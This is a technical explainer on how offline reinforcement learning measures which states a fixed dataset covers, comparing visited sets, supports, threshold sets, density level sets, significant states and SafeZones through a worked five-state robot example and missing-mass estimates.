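# Reachable state sets of offline datasets as coverage measures for safe reinforcement learning

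## Background: decision processes, fixed datasets and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset of past experience and cannot try anything new. The dataset provides direct evidence only about the states it reaches, so the set of those states is one measure of how much of the problem the data covers. This measure matters most when some states are dangerous, because a program that leaves the covered states is acting on guesses.

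Researchers have no agreed name or definition for the reachable state set of an offline dataset. Offline learning theory, exploration theory, control theory and safe reinforcement learning each use a closely related concept, and these concepts can differ on a given state even in a problem with only five states. The four fields do share a basic vocabulary.

### Decision processes and a robot

A Markov decision process is the standard model of making decisions step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting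 state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps in a trajectory. Some papers instead let trajectories run forever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reconciles the two conventions by assuming that every process ends, within the horizon, in an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward.

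In this example, a robot begins at Start (S). The behaviour policy, which produces the dataset, sends it to the Hall (A) with probability 0.9 and to the Ledge (L) with probability 0.1. The Hall leads to the Dock (G). At the Ledge, the behaviour policy chooses "careful" with probability 0.8 and "fast" with probability 0.2. "Careful" always leads to the Dock, while "fast" leads to the Dock or the Pit (X) with probability 0.5 each. The Dock and the Pit are final states. A third action at Start, "shortcut", leads straight to the Dock, but the behaviour policy never takes it, so the dataset doesn't show where it leads.

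The reach probability p(s) is the probability that one trajectory of a given policy visits state s at least once. For the behaviour policy, we calculate it by multiplying the probabilities along each route to s and adding the products. The only route to the Pit goes through the Ledge and "fast", so p(Pit) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. Every other trajectory ends at the Dock, so p(Dock) = 0.99.

Occupancy measures something else, namely how much of its time a policy spends in a state. One version gives a separate distribution for each time step. In the discounted version, which Jiang and Xie use, the occupancy of a state is

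d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s),

where t counts steps from zero and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values add up to 1. The same formula works for state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9 the robot's numbers are these:

| State | Reach probability | Discounted occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Start (S) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hall (A) | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Ledge (L) | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Dock (G) | 0.99 | 0.8019 |
| Pit (X) | 0.01 | 0.0081 |

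The Ledge and the Pit have almost the same occupancy, although the robot is ten times as likely to visit the Ledge, because it crosses the Ledge in one step but stays in the Pit once it enters. Reach probability is therefore the right measure of whether a bad event happens at all, since occupancy can overestimate or underestimate that probability. The expected undiscounted number of steps spent in a set of states can only overestimate it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of ever entering the set is at most this number. The two are equal when no trajectory spends more than one step in the set.

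### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a good policy from an offline dataset, a fixed collection of recorded transitions or trajectories, without further interaction. Jiang and Xie point out that online experimentation is harmless in a simulator but can have serious consequences when patients or customers are part of the environment. Learning from logs of normal operation avoids that risk. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes offline coverage as inherited from the behaviour policy, so the learner cannot improve it and can only protect itself against the gaps. Theorists usually express the size of these gaps as a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a target policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes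 trajectories collected by running a behaviour policy from transitions drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Independent transitions can include states that no earlier step in the data led to, so the probability of reaching a state under the behaviour policy makes sense only for trajectories.

Most of the trouble with gaps arises in the value function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

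r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state. The maximum runs over every action available at s′, including those the dataset never shows there. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces what follows: if Q overestimates one of the missing actions, the maximum selects it, and the error spreads backwards into the values of earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error, the assignment of unrealistic values to state-action pairs that the data lacks.

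Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning from a fixed dataset, with one table entry per state-action pair, converges to a table in which every unseen pair keeps its initial value. The robot's shortcut is one such pair. Suppose that reaching the Dock earns a reward of 1. If the programmer initialised the table at 5, the learner will value "shortcut" above every other action at Start and always take it; if at 0, it will never take it. The shortcut leads to the Dock, but the dataset would be the same if it led to the Pit, so neither choice depends on where the shortcut leads.

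A neural network replaces the initial number with an extrapolation from similar pairs, which is still "effectively a guess" (*For SALE*, 2023). These guesses tend to be too high where there is no data to correct them. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared recorded actions with the actions that maximise a learned Q. The recorded actions averaged around 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the maximising actions were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, which the data did not cover.

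Fujimoto and colleagues measured the damage on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, a standard deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same stream of data. One agent took the actions that produced the data, and the other only learned from it. The second agent did markedly worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable, although the algorithm and the data were identical. Training on one million transitions from an expert did not help either, because the learner overvalued actions the expert never took and soon drifted to them. An online agent also overvalues some actions, but it lowers its estimate after trying them and getting a worse result than expected. An offline agent cannot try the actions, so it never gets this correction.

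Besides missing actions, Fujimoto and colleagues list a bias from small samples of random outcomes, which directly affects safety. A hundred robot trajectories contain on average two uses of "fast". If there are exactly two, the chance that both ended at the Dock is one in four, and in that case "fast" looks perfectly safe in the data. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that earlier methods lowered the value of unfamiliar actions in given states but ignored the errors that arise when the state itself is unfamiliar.

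The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each policy by a lower bound that falls where data is scarce. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) explain why a lower bound is needed in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate tolerates underestimates fairly well, because it needs only one good option whose estimate is not far too low. But a single large overestimate can make it choose a bad option. To be safe, a learner that takes its estimates at face value would need data informative about every policy it might choose. Buckman and colleagues note that such a learner can fail even with practically unlimited data from a near-optimal policy, because that data contains little information about the alternatives.

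Suppose the hundred trajectories split exactly as expected, with 90 trips through the Hall, eight uses of "careful" and two of "fast", and suppose both fast runs were lucky. All three options then have a perfect record of reaching the Dock, so their average success rates are equal, but their lower confidence bounds differ. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound on the success rate is about 0.22 for two successes in two tries, 0.69 for eight in eight and 0.97 for 90 in 90. The pessimistic learner goes through the Hall because it has the highest bound. The shortcut has no tries, so its bound is zero. The learner never uses it, although it is direct and harmless, and pessimism accepts such losses.

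Online learners commonly do the reverse of pessimism and rank options by an upper bound, which leads them to try uncertain options and learn about them. How special pessimism is remains debatable. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves it close to optimal in one class of linear models, whereas *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) cites results in which many other rules have equally good worst-case performance under the most natural way of scoring algorithms. The second paper still defends pessimism as an effective way to get guarantees that depend on how well the data covers one comparison policy instead of the whole problem.

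### Two meanings of safety

Nothing so far distinguishes a low reward from a disaster. Safe reinforcement learning does so by adding a constraint to the search for reward, and the constraint comes in two common forms. The first attaches a cost c(s) ≥ 0 to undesirable states and limits the expected total over a trajectory:

E[Σₜ c(sₜ)] ≤ κ,

where κ is the permitted budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form to learn from a behaviour policy's recorded trajectories. Wachi and colleagues explain its popularity: the cost has the same mathematical shape as the reward, so existing algorithms can handle a weighted combination of the two. In 2024 they found that most work on safe offline learning relied on it.

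The second form marks certain states as unsafe and requires the policy never to enter them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) states this as a total cost that must stay at zero. If costs cannot be negative, this is equivalent to the first form with κ = 0, up to events of probability zero. For any larger budget, the two forms differ, because the first limits only the expected cost. A policy that scrapes a wall on every run, at a cost of 0.1, has the same expected cost as one that falls into a pit on one run in ten, at a cost of 1. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) object that the expected form bounds violations in aggregate and does not address them at individual states. They ask instead whether some policy could satisfy the constraint at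 every future step from a given state, a question known in control theory as viability. The strict form usually leads to a lower reward.

A constraint between these two limits the reach probability, which is the probability that a trajectory ever enters the unsafe set, to a chosen level. Wachi and colleagues call it a joint chance constraint and report that it is hard to optimise directly, so most methods approximate it, for instance by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. By the inequality above, limiting that number to the same level is at least as strict.

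In the offline setting, data may be missing under either form, and a pessimistic learner must underestimate reward but overestimate hazard. Keswani and colleagues do this by training two estimates of each quantity and using the lower one for reward and the higher one for hazard. Their datasets contain both safe and unsafe trajectories. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* addresses the harder case in which the data contain no unsafe examples, so its learner must rely on a separate description of the constraint to know what to avoid.

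For the robot, let the Pit be the only unsafe state, with a cost of 1 on entry. The behaviour policy then has an expected cost of 0.01, which is within a budget of 0.05 but violates the strict requirement. This expected cost is the product 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, in which only the last factor is set by the building. The other two depend on the behaviour policy, and a learner can change them. The Pit may therefore not be negligible for a policy learned from the data, even though it is negligible under the data.

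## When a state counts as reached under a dataset

The robot's behaviour policy ends in the Pit on one trajectory in a hundred. Whether the Pit counts as reached under the dataset depends on the definition, and no definition is standard. Some researchers require a recorded visit, and some accept any positive probability of a visit. Others require a minimum probability, either under the behaviour policy or under whichever policy is most likely to reach the state. Definitions of a "significant" state also differ. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) calls a state significant if some policy reaches it with at least a chosen probability. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) continues that line of work but defines significance by the probabilities under a single given policy.

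### Recorded visits and positive probabilities

The visited set contains the states that appear in the dataset. A program can list them by reading the data once, without a model of the environment or knowledge of the behaviour policy. The set is random, however, because a second dataset collected in the same way may contain different states. A hundred robot trajectories include the Pit with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, so more than a third of such datasets do not include it.

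Fujimoto and colleagues work with visited state-action pairs. In any recorded state, their batch-constrained policies choose only actions recorded there. To follow such a policy to the end of a trajectory, the learner needs a coherent dataset, in which every recorded next state is either final or has a recorded action. A dataset of complete trajectories is always coherent, but one of isolated transitions may not be. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the dataset gives the exact value of a policy, for every possible reward, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. One visit to each pair is enough in such an environment because the pair always has the same outcome, whereas one use of "fast" at the Ledge shows only one of two possible outcomes.

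A stricter definition requires a minimum number of visits. Jin and colleagues use one in their analysis of a variant of R-max, an older exploration algorithm. Their "known set" contains the states in which the learner has tried every action at least m times at the time step in question. The robot's Start is not in the known set for any m, since the behaviour policy never tries the shortcut. In a dataset with eight uses of "careful" and two of "fast", the Ledge is in the known set only if m is at most 2.

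The support contains every state with positive probability under the data distribution. It depends on the behaviour policy and the environment but not on the sample, so the robot's support always consists of all five states, even when the Pit is missing from the data. A state visited even once must be in the support, but no finite dataset can prove that a state is outside it.

The weakness of the support is that it treats probabilities of 0.01 and one in a billion alike. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) identifies another quantity that offline theory requires, the smallest visitation probability of a state-action pair under the behaviour policy. Among the robot's recorded choices at Start, the Hall and the Ledge, this minimum is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for "fast". If it were one in a billion, the support would include a pair that no realistic dataset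 contains. The support can be even less informative in a continuous space, because if the behaviour policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the support may include every state, however remote.

### Minimum probabilities and densities

The threshold set excludes rare states with a cut-off β on the reach probability:

{s : p(s) ≥ β}.

Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, study this set as a simple baseline. With β = 0.05 it contains the robot's Start, Hall, Ledge and Dock but not the Pit. Like the support, it depends on the behaviour policy and the environment and is the same for every dataset the policy could produce. Someone who knows both the policy and the environment can calculate p(s) exactly, but a learner with only data has to estimate it as the share of trajectories that visit s, and may misclassify states whose probability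 is close to β. The estimate requires whole trajectories, because shuffled transitions don't show how many trajectories visited s.

In a continuous space, the probability of hitting any exact state is usually zero, so researchers use a density P(s, a) instead. Its integral over a region is the probability that a recorded transition lies in that region. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, take "in-distribution" to mean membership of the level set

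D_c = {(s, a) : P(s, a) ≥ c}.

The true density is unknown, so a program must first fit a density model to the data, and the resulting set depends on that fit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may still be wrong for pairs inside D_c. They adopt the condition because it is simple and common, then look for subsets of D_c in which a controller can keep the system.

The value of c has meaning only relative to the units of measurement. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides its density by 100 at every point. Like occupancy, a density over transitions is higher at states where the policy stays for a long time. For discrete states a density is a probability, so the robot's discounted occupancies can serve as an example. At the Ledge, "careful" has an occupancy of 0.0072 and "fast" 0.0018, while the Pit has 0.0081. A level set with c = 0.0075 therefore includes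 the Pit but no action at the Ledge.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) build such a cut-off into a learning algorithm in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. They estimate μ(s, a), the probability of a state-action pair in the data, and if the estimate is below a threshold b, they replace the pair's future value with zero, the lowest value possible in their setting. In their small experiments, b is 10 divided by the number of samples, so if μ is estimated by simple counting, a pair is accepted once it has appeared ten times, and the set of accepted pairs can grow with the dataset.

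Other algorithms apply a threshold only to the probability of the action given the state. BCQ, the deep learning algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, is one of them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, BCQ permits action a in state s if

G(a | s) ≥ τ · maxₐ′ G(a′ | s),

where G is a learned model of the behaviour policy and τ is a number between 0 and 1. At the Ledge, "fast" is a quarter as likely as "careful", so BCQ permits it for any τ up to 0.25. The ratio would be the same if the behaviour policy visited the Ledge once in a million trajectories, and a learner could then rely on one lucky run.

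Liu and colleagues demonstrated the consequences in two small decision processes, running each algorithm 100 times at a range of sample sizes. In one process, the earlier algorithms succeeded less often as the data grew, because rare transitions began to appear and the algorithms relied on values estimated from very few examples. They recovered only when the samples became very large. Liu and colleagues' algorithms, which require each state-action pair to be common enough in the data, found the optimal policy in both processes. This is good evidence against counting every visited pair as covered, though the processes were designed to expose the problem and don't show how often it occurs in practice.

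### States that some policy can reach

The significant states of Jin and colleagues do not depend on a dataset at all. In their definition, a state s at step h is δ-significant if

max_π P_h^π(s) ≥ δ,

where P_h^π(s) is the probability that policy π is in s at step h. Because the maximum is over all policies, significance is a property of the environment alone. Jin and colleagues illustrate it with a starting state and four possible destinations. No action leads to one of these, and the best action reaches another with probability one in a million. With δ = 10⁻⁵, both are insignificant.

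A robot policy that always chooses the Ledge and then "fast" reaches the Pit with probability 0.5. The Pit is therefore significant for every δ up to 0.5, even though the behaviour policy reaches it with probability only 0.01.

An offline dataset is not enough to determine which states are significant. The recorded transitions may give an estimate below 1 for the maximum probability of reaching the Pit, but the true maximum would be 1 if the unrecorded shortcut led there. Jin and colleagues approximate the maximum by exploring. For each state and step, they run an online learner that receives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is the one most likely to reach the state at that step. They combine the resulting policies to collect data with a coverage guarantee for all significant states.

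Ridel and Cohen call a combination of state, action and step ω-significant for a policy if the policy visits it with probability above ω. For the behaviour policy, the ω-significant combinations form a threshold set broken down by action and time step. They apply the definition to an exploration policy built for the purpose and prove that any other policy has only a low probability of visiting the combinations that are not ω-significant for it, but this guarantee does not extend to an ordinary behaviour policy.

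The table lists the robot's states under each definition. A state counts as part of the density level set if at least one of its actions does.

| Set | Depends on | Can it be computed from data? | Robot's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited set | The sample | Yes, exactly | S, A, L, G, and X in about 63% of datasets of 100 trajectories |
| Support | Behaviour policy and environment | A visit proves membership, but nothing proves absence | S, A, L, G, X |
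| Threshold set, β = 0.05 | Behaviour policy and environment | Estimated, with errors near β | S, A, L, G |
| Density level set, c = 0.0075 | Behaviour policy, environment and units | Estimated with a density model | S, A, G, X |
| Significant states, δ = 0.05 | Environment | No, it requires exploration | S, A, L, G, X |

The threshold set suits an offline dataset best when the aim is to identify the states that the behaviour policy regularly visits. The set does not change from sample to sample or depend on how long each stay lasts, and a learner can estimate it without exploring. It does not show which states a different policy would reach.

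### States or state-action pairs

A dataset can have gaps that show up in its set of state-action pairs but not in its set of states. Every trajectory includes the robot's Start, but none takes the "shortcut" action there. The shortcut leads to the Dock, which is already in the visited set. A batch-constrained learner still cannot use the shortcut, however well the data covers the Dock.

Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024) relax this restriction in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* by permitting an unrecorded action if it leads to a recorded state. Their learner estimates Q(s, s′), the value of moving from s to s′, and maximises over next states that are both in the dataset and reachable from s in one step. A separate model then supplies an action that makes the move. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, the resulting policy is never worse than the batch-constrained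 one. They also note that covering every state-action pair takes at least |S| × |A| records, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, while covering every state can take as few as |S|.

In their theory, Hepburn and colleagues get this saving by assuming that it is known which states can be reached from which. They define s′ as reachable from s if some action leads from s to s′ with certainty. In a maze, the layout provides this information. Elsewhere, they have to learn it from the same dataset. The robot's data contain no information about where the shortcut leads, so the learner would need a floor plan or another outside source to know that it is harmless. The action "fast" does not meet the definition, because neither of its two outcomes is certain.

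The number of covered states can overstate what a learner knows about the effects of its actions. Counting state-action pairs is more cautious when the environment is random or when there is no independent way to know where an unrecorded action leads.

### How low the threshold should be

A threshold is unavoidable because "non-negligible" has no fixed meaning. A 0.01 probability of ending in the Pit is small for one trajectory, but over 500 trajectories the robot has a 99 per cent chance of ending there at least once. Small probabilities also add up across states. Suppose the building had a hundred parallel corridors in place of the Hall, and the behaviour policy used each with probability 0.009. At β = 0.05, the threshold set would exclude every corridor, and about 91 per cent of trajectories would pass through a state outside the set.

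The threshold β should fall as the number of states grows. If every excluded state has a reach probability below β, the probability that a trajectory visits any of them is at most |S|β. Setting β = ρ/|S| keeps this probability below a chosen level ρ. The horizon H does not appear in this rule because p(s) is already the probability of visiting s at any point in the trajectory.

The horizon does matter when the threshold applies to each time step separately, because a trajectory then has H opportunities to visit a rare state. It matters a second time when the aim is an accurate estimate of a policy's value. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, a mistake about one state can change the value by up to H. Jin and colleagues combine the two effects. At each step, the insignificant states contribute at most H·|S|·δ to the error, so over H steps they contribute at most H²|S|δ. Setting

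δ = ε / (2|S|H²)

limits this contribution to ε/2, where ε is the permitted error. The threshold of Ridel and Cohen is of the order ε/(|S||A|H²), up to logarithmic factors, with |A| included because they also distinguish actions.

These rules are worst-case bounds and can give tiny thresholds. For a grid with 900 states, trajectories of 300 steps and ρ = 0.1, the first rule gives β of about 0.0001. With a permitted error of 3, which is one per cent of the largest possible total reward, the rule of Jin and colleagues gives δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For a state exactly at that threshold, even the policy most likely to reach it would be there at the given step only about once in 50 million trajectories. Lowering the threshold admits more states, but there is too little data on the added states to support conclusions about them.

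For the robot, with five states, two steps and ε = 0.1, the same formula gives 0.0025, so a threshold set with this cut-off would include the Pit. With ρ = 0.05, the rule β = ρ/|S| gives 0.01, which also includes the Pit, just barely. The larger value β = 0.05 excludes the Pit and still meets the target, because the Pit is the only state left out and its probability is 0.01. Measuring how often trajectories leave the set, when possible, is more informative than using the general rule.

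### Sets that trajectories rarely leave

Cohen and colleagues make this measurement the centre of what they call the SafeZone problem. For a set of states F and a random trajectory τ of a given policy, the escape probability is

Δ(F) = Pr(τ ⊄ F),

the probability that the trajectory contains at least one state outside F. A trajectory with one outside state counts the same as a trajectory with fifty. F is a (ρ, k)-SafeZone if its escape probability is at most ρ and it has at most k states. The size limit is necessary because the set of all states has an escape probability of zero and distinguishes nothing. The smallest size that achieves a given ρ is k*(ρ), or k* for short.

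The robot's threshold set {S, A, L, G} has an escape probability of 0.01 under the behaviour policy, since only trajectories that end in the Pit leave it. Removing the Ledge raises this probability to 0.1. The smallest SafeZone is therefore {S, A, G} for ρ = 0.1 and {S, A, L, G} for ρ = 0.05.

Cohen and colleagues define the problem for one policy, but their definition also covers a dataset from several policies, which can be treated as one mixed policy that picks among them at random for each trajectory. If the transition probabilities are known, the escape probability of a set F is easy to calculate by merging all states outside F into one absorbing state and computing the probability of being there at the end of the horizon. Otherwise, one can estimate it by the share of trajectories that leave F. If F is the set of visited states, this estimate requires fresh trajectories, because those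 that produced F never leave it.

Choosing a good set is harder than evaluating one. The k most visited states may not contain a single complete trajectory, even though choosing them minimises the expected number of different states outside the set that a trajectory visits. Suppose another robot takes a lift from Start with probability 0.6, then goes to one of three equally likely floors. Otherwise it goes through the Hall to the Dock. The reach probabilities are 1 for Start, 0.6 for the lift, 0.4 each for the Hall and the Dock, and 0.2 for each floor. The three most visited states are Start, the lift and either the Hall or the Dock, and every trajectory leaves that set. The set of Start, Hall and Dock contains 40 per cent of trajectories. Cohen and colleagues describe a "lite" version of an office program, built from the most popular 90 per cent of its states, that might lack the state that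 lets users save their work.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Cohen and colleagues prove this even for a horizon of two steps and known transition probabilities. They use a graph in which every point has d neighbours and a policy that walks at random for two steps. If k points are all connected to one another, a walk that starts at one of them stays among them with probability ((k − 1)/d)². Any other set of k points has a lower probability. An efficient solver for the SafeZone problem could therefore find fully connected groups of a given size in such graphs, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is easy for a horizon of one step, because the most likely next states are the best choice.

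### Approximate solutions

Cohen and colleagues therefore accept a somewhat larger set and a somewhat higher escape probability than the optimum. They compare four methods:

| Method | Escape probability | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with β = ρ/k* | At most 2ρ | At most k*H/ρ |
| Simulation | At most 2ρ | Of order k*H ln k* |
| Most likely states at each step | At most ρH | At most k* |
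| Main algorithm | At most 2ρ + 2ε | At most (2 + δ)k* |

The user chooses the small numbers ε and δ. The bounds for simulation and the main algorithm hold with probability at least 0.99. The bound for the most likely states at each step applies only if each state belongs to one time step.

The threshold bound follows from a comparison with an optimal set F*. A trajectory that leaves the threshold set either also leaves F*, which has probability at most ρ, or visits a state in F* whose reach probability is below β. There are at most k* such states, so the probability of leaving the threshold set is at most ρ + k*β, which equals 2ρ when β = ρ/k*. The size bound holds because a trajectory visits at most about H different states, so at most about H/β states can have a reach probability of β or higher. In practice k* is unknown, and a user can replace it with |S|, which lowers the threshold.

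The simulation method samples trajectories and keeps every state they visit, so its output is a visited set. With (1/β) ln(k*/0.005) trajectories, this set probably contains every state of F* that meets the threshold, in which case the escape bound is the same as before. But because the method treats all trajectories alike, a rare trajectory outside F* can add up to H states while barely reducing the escape probability. Cohen and colleagues construct cases in which the size bounds of both methods are tight up to a constant factor.

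Their main algorithm corrects for the number of states that each trajectory adds:

1. Start with the initial state alone.
2. Sample a trajectory and count the states in it that are not yet in the set.
3. If there are n > 0 such states, add the whole trajectory with probability 1/n.
4. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from new samples, and stop when the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε.

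A trajectory that would add n states is accepted with probability 1/n, so it adds one state in expectation. The expected number of unnecessary states added per sample is therefore at most the probability that a trajectory leaves F*, which is at most ρ. While the current set has an escape probability of at least 2ρ, a trajectory stays in F* but leaves the current set with probability at least ρ, so each sample adds at least as many useful states as unnecessary ones in expectation. Since there are only k* useful states, the expected size of the result is at most 2k*. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the smallest result gives the bound in the table.

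Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 30-by-30 grid. A simulated agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge within 300 steps. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent drifts downwards. Under the policy, the agent moves right until it reaches the right edge, then moves up. The researchers built the sets from 2,000 trajectories and evaluated them on another 2,000. A set of 250 of the 900 squares contained more than 80 per cent of the trajectories.

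With only 60 squares, the greedy method chose disconnected squares that contained no trajectory. The main algorithm chose squares that contained several complete trajectories, so its coverage was above zero. It also did better than the simpler methods overall. These results come from a single small environment and were far better than the guarantees. For ρ = 0.2, the main algorithm's bounds allow an escape probability of slightly more than 0.4 and up to about 500 squares, while the size bounds of the threshold and simulation methods can exceed the number of squares in the grid.

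In the same grid, a second policy went to the middle first and then right. For this policy, 14 per cent of the squares contained more than 85 per cent of the trajectories under all three methods, about half as many squares as before. The second policy took longer to reach the goal, so a compact SafeZone does not mean that the policy is efficient.

A state in the set can still be harmful. In this problem, "safe" means that the policy rarely leaves the set, and the definition doesn't describe hazards. Cohen and colleagues present the problem as a form of anomaly detection, with leaving the set as the anomaly. If the robot's behaviour policy always took the Ledge and "fast", the robot would enter the Pit on half of its trajectories. Any set with an escape probability below 0.5 would then have to include the Pit.

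The escape probability also applies only to the policy used to calculate it. Under the behaviour policy, {S, A, L, G} is a better set than {S, A, G} because it reduces the escape probability from 0.1 to 0.01. For a new policy it may be more dangerous, since only the Ledge leads to the Pit. A policy that always chooses the Ledge and then "fast" uses only recorded actions, but it leaves {S, A, L, G} with probability 0.5. This is fifty times the behaviour policy's escape probability, because the new policy is ten times as likely to choose the Ledge and five times as likely to choose "fast" once there.

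## How the set grows with more data

Whether a dataset includes a rare state such as the Pit depends on luck and on the number of trajectories. If one trajectory visits a state with probability p, then n independent trajectories all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The state is therefore in the visited set with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A state that each trajectory has a 0.1 probability of visiting has a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing within 50 trajectories, but one with a probability of 0.001 will probably still be missing after 500.

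### How many trajectories are enough

The same formula shows how much data it takes to find every state in a threshold set. Suppose the set has k states, each with a reach probability of at least β. After n trajectories, any one of them is missing with probability at most (1 − β)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−βn). The probability that at least one is missing is at most the sum of these, k·e^(−βn). To keep this below a chosen risk of failure δ, it is enough that

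n ≥ ln(k/δ) / β.

At β = 0.05 the robot's threshold set has four states, so 88 trajectories are enough to reach all of them with probability 0.95. Halving β would double this number, while doubling k would add only 14. The rule is cautious because it treats every state as if its reach probability were exactly β. The Ledge is the only uncommon state in this set, and 29 trajectories are enough to reach it with probability 0.95.

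The visited set keeps growing after it contains every state in the threshold set. After 88 trajectories it also includes the Pit in 59 per cent of datasets, and with enough data it will include the whole support. Sets that require a minimum number of visits grow more slowly. The behaviour policy uses "fast" on 2 per cent of trajectories, so it takes 149 trajectories to record at least one use with probability 0.95, and about 780 to record at least ten with the same probability.

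The table follows the robot's dataset as it grows.

| Trajectories | Ledge missing | Pit missing | "Fast" has succeeded and never failed | Average chance that a new trajectory leaves the visited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 9% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 37% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 300 | Below 0.01% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |

At 100 trajectories, the Pit is missing with probability 0.366, and "fast" is missing with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133. The difference, about 23 per cent, is the share of datasets in which "fast" looks safe because it appears but the Pit does not. This risk at first rises with more data, because more datasets include "fast". It peaks at about 25 per cent near 69 trajectories, then falls as more datasets include the Pit. This matches the temporary setback that Liu and colleagues saw as their data grew.

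### Missing mass

The last column of the table is closely related to the missing mass, the probability that a distribution gives to outcomes absent from a sample of it. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, mention fish in a pond and words in a language as typical uses. If outcome s has probability p(s) and the n samples are independent, the expected missing mass is

Σₛ p(s) · (1 − p(s))ⁿ.

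Common outcomes contribute little to this sum because they are rarely missing, and very rare outcomes contribute little because their probabilities are so small. An outcome with probability 1/(n + 1) contributes the most, but no more than 1/(e·n), or about 0.37/n. With |S| possible outcomes, the expected missing mass is therefore at most 0.37·|S|/n.

The argument still works if p(s) is a reach probability. The sum then bounds the chance, averaged over datasets, that a new trajectory of the behaviour policy visits at least one missing state. This bound does not depend on the horizon. For the robot at n = 100, the bound is 1.8 per cent and the true average is 0.4 per cent. For a single dataset, the chance is almost always 1 per cent if the Pit is missing and almost always zero if it is present.

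The bound is useless when there are far more states than samples. A thousand draws from a million equally likely states leave at least 99.9 per cent of the probability on unseen states.

The missing mass of a single dataset can also exceed its expected value. *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) proves that it does so by more than ε with probability at most exp(−nε²), however many outcomes there are. At 95 per cent confidence, the excess is therefore at most about 0.17 for 100 samples and 0.017 for 10,000. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a bound that is tighter when there are few outcomes. It limits the excess to 3√|S|·ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.1, where |S| is the number of outcomes. For five outcomes and 10,000 samples, this gives 0.002 at 95 per cent confidence. Even bounds of this kind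 can be loose. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes a situation in which the missing mass is typically of order 1/n, while the best earlier bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of outcomes.

### Estimating what is missing

All these formulas require either the probabilities or the number of possible states. The Good–Turing estimate requires neither, because it is the number of outcomes that appear exactly once divided by the sample size n. Good published it in 1953, and Berend and Kontorovich recount that Alan Turing had developed it during his wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

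*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why the Good–Turing estimate works. Leaving out each sample in turn shows whether it would have been new to a dataset made up of the others. The fraction of samples that would have been new is exactly the Good–Turing estimate. Likewise, the fraction of trajectories that contain a state no other trajectory visits estimates the chance that the next trajectory will leave the visited set. This requires no new trajectories, because each existing one is tested against the others.

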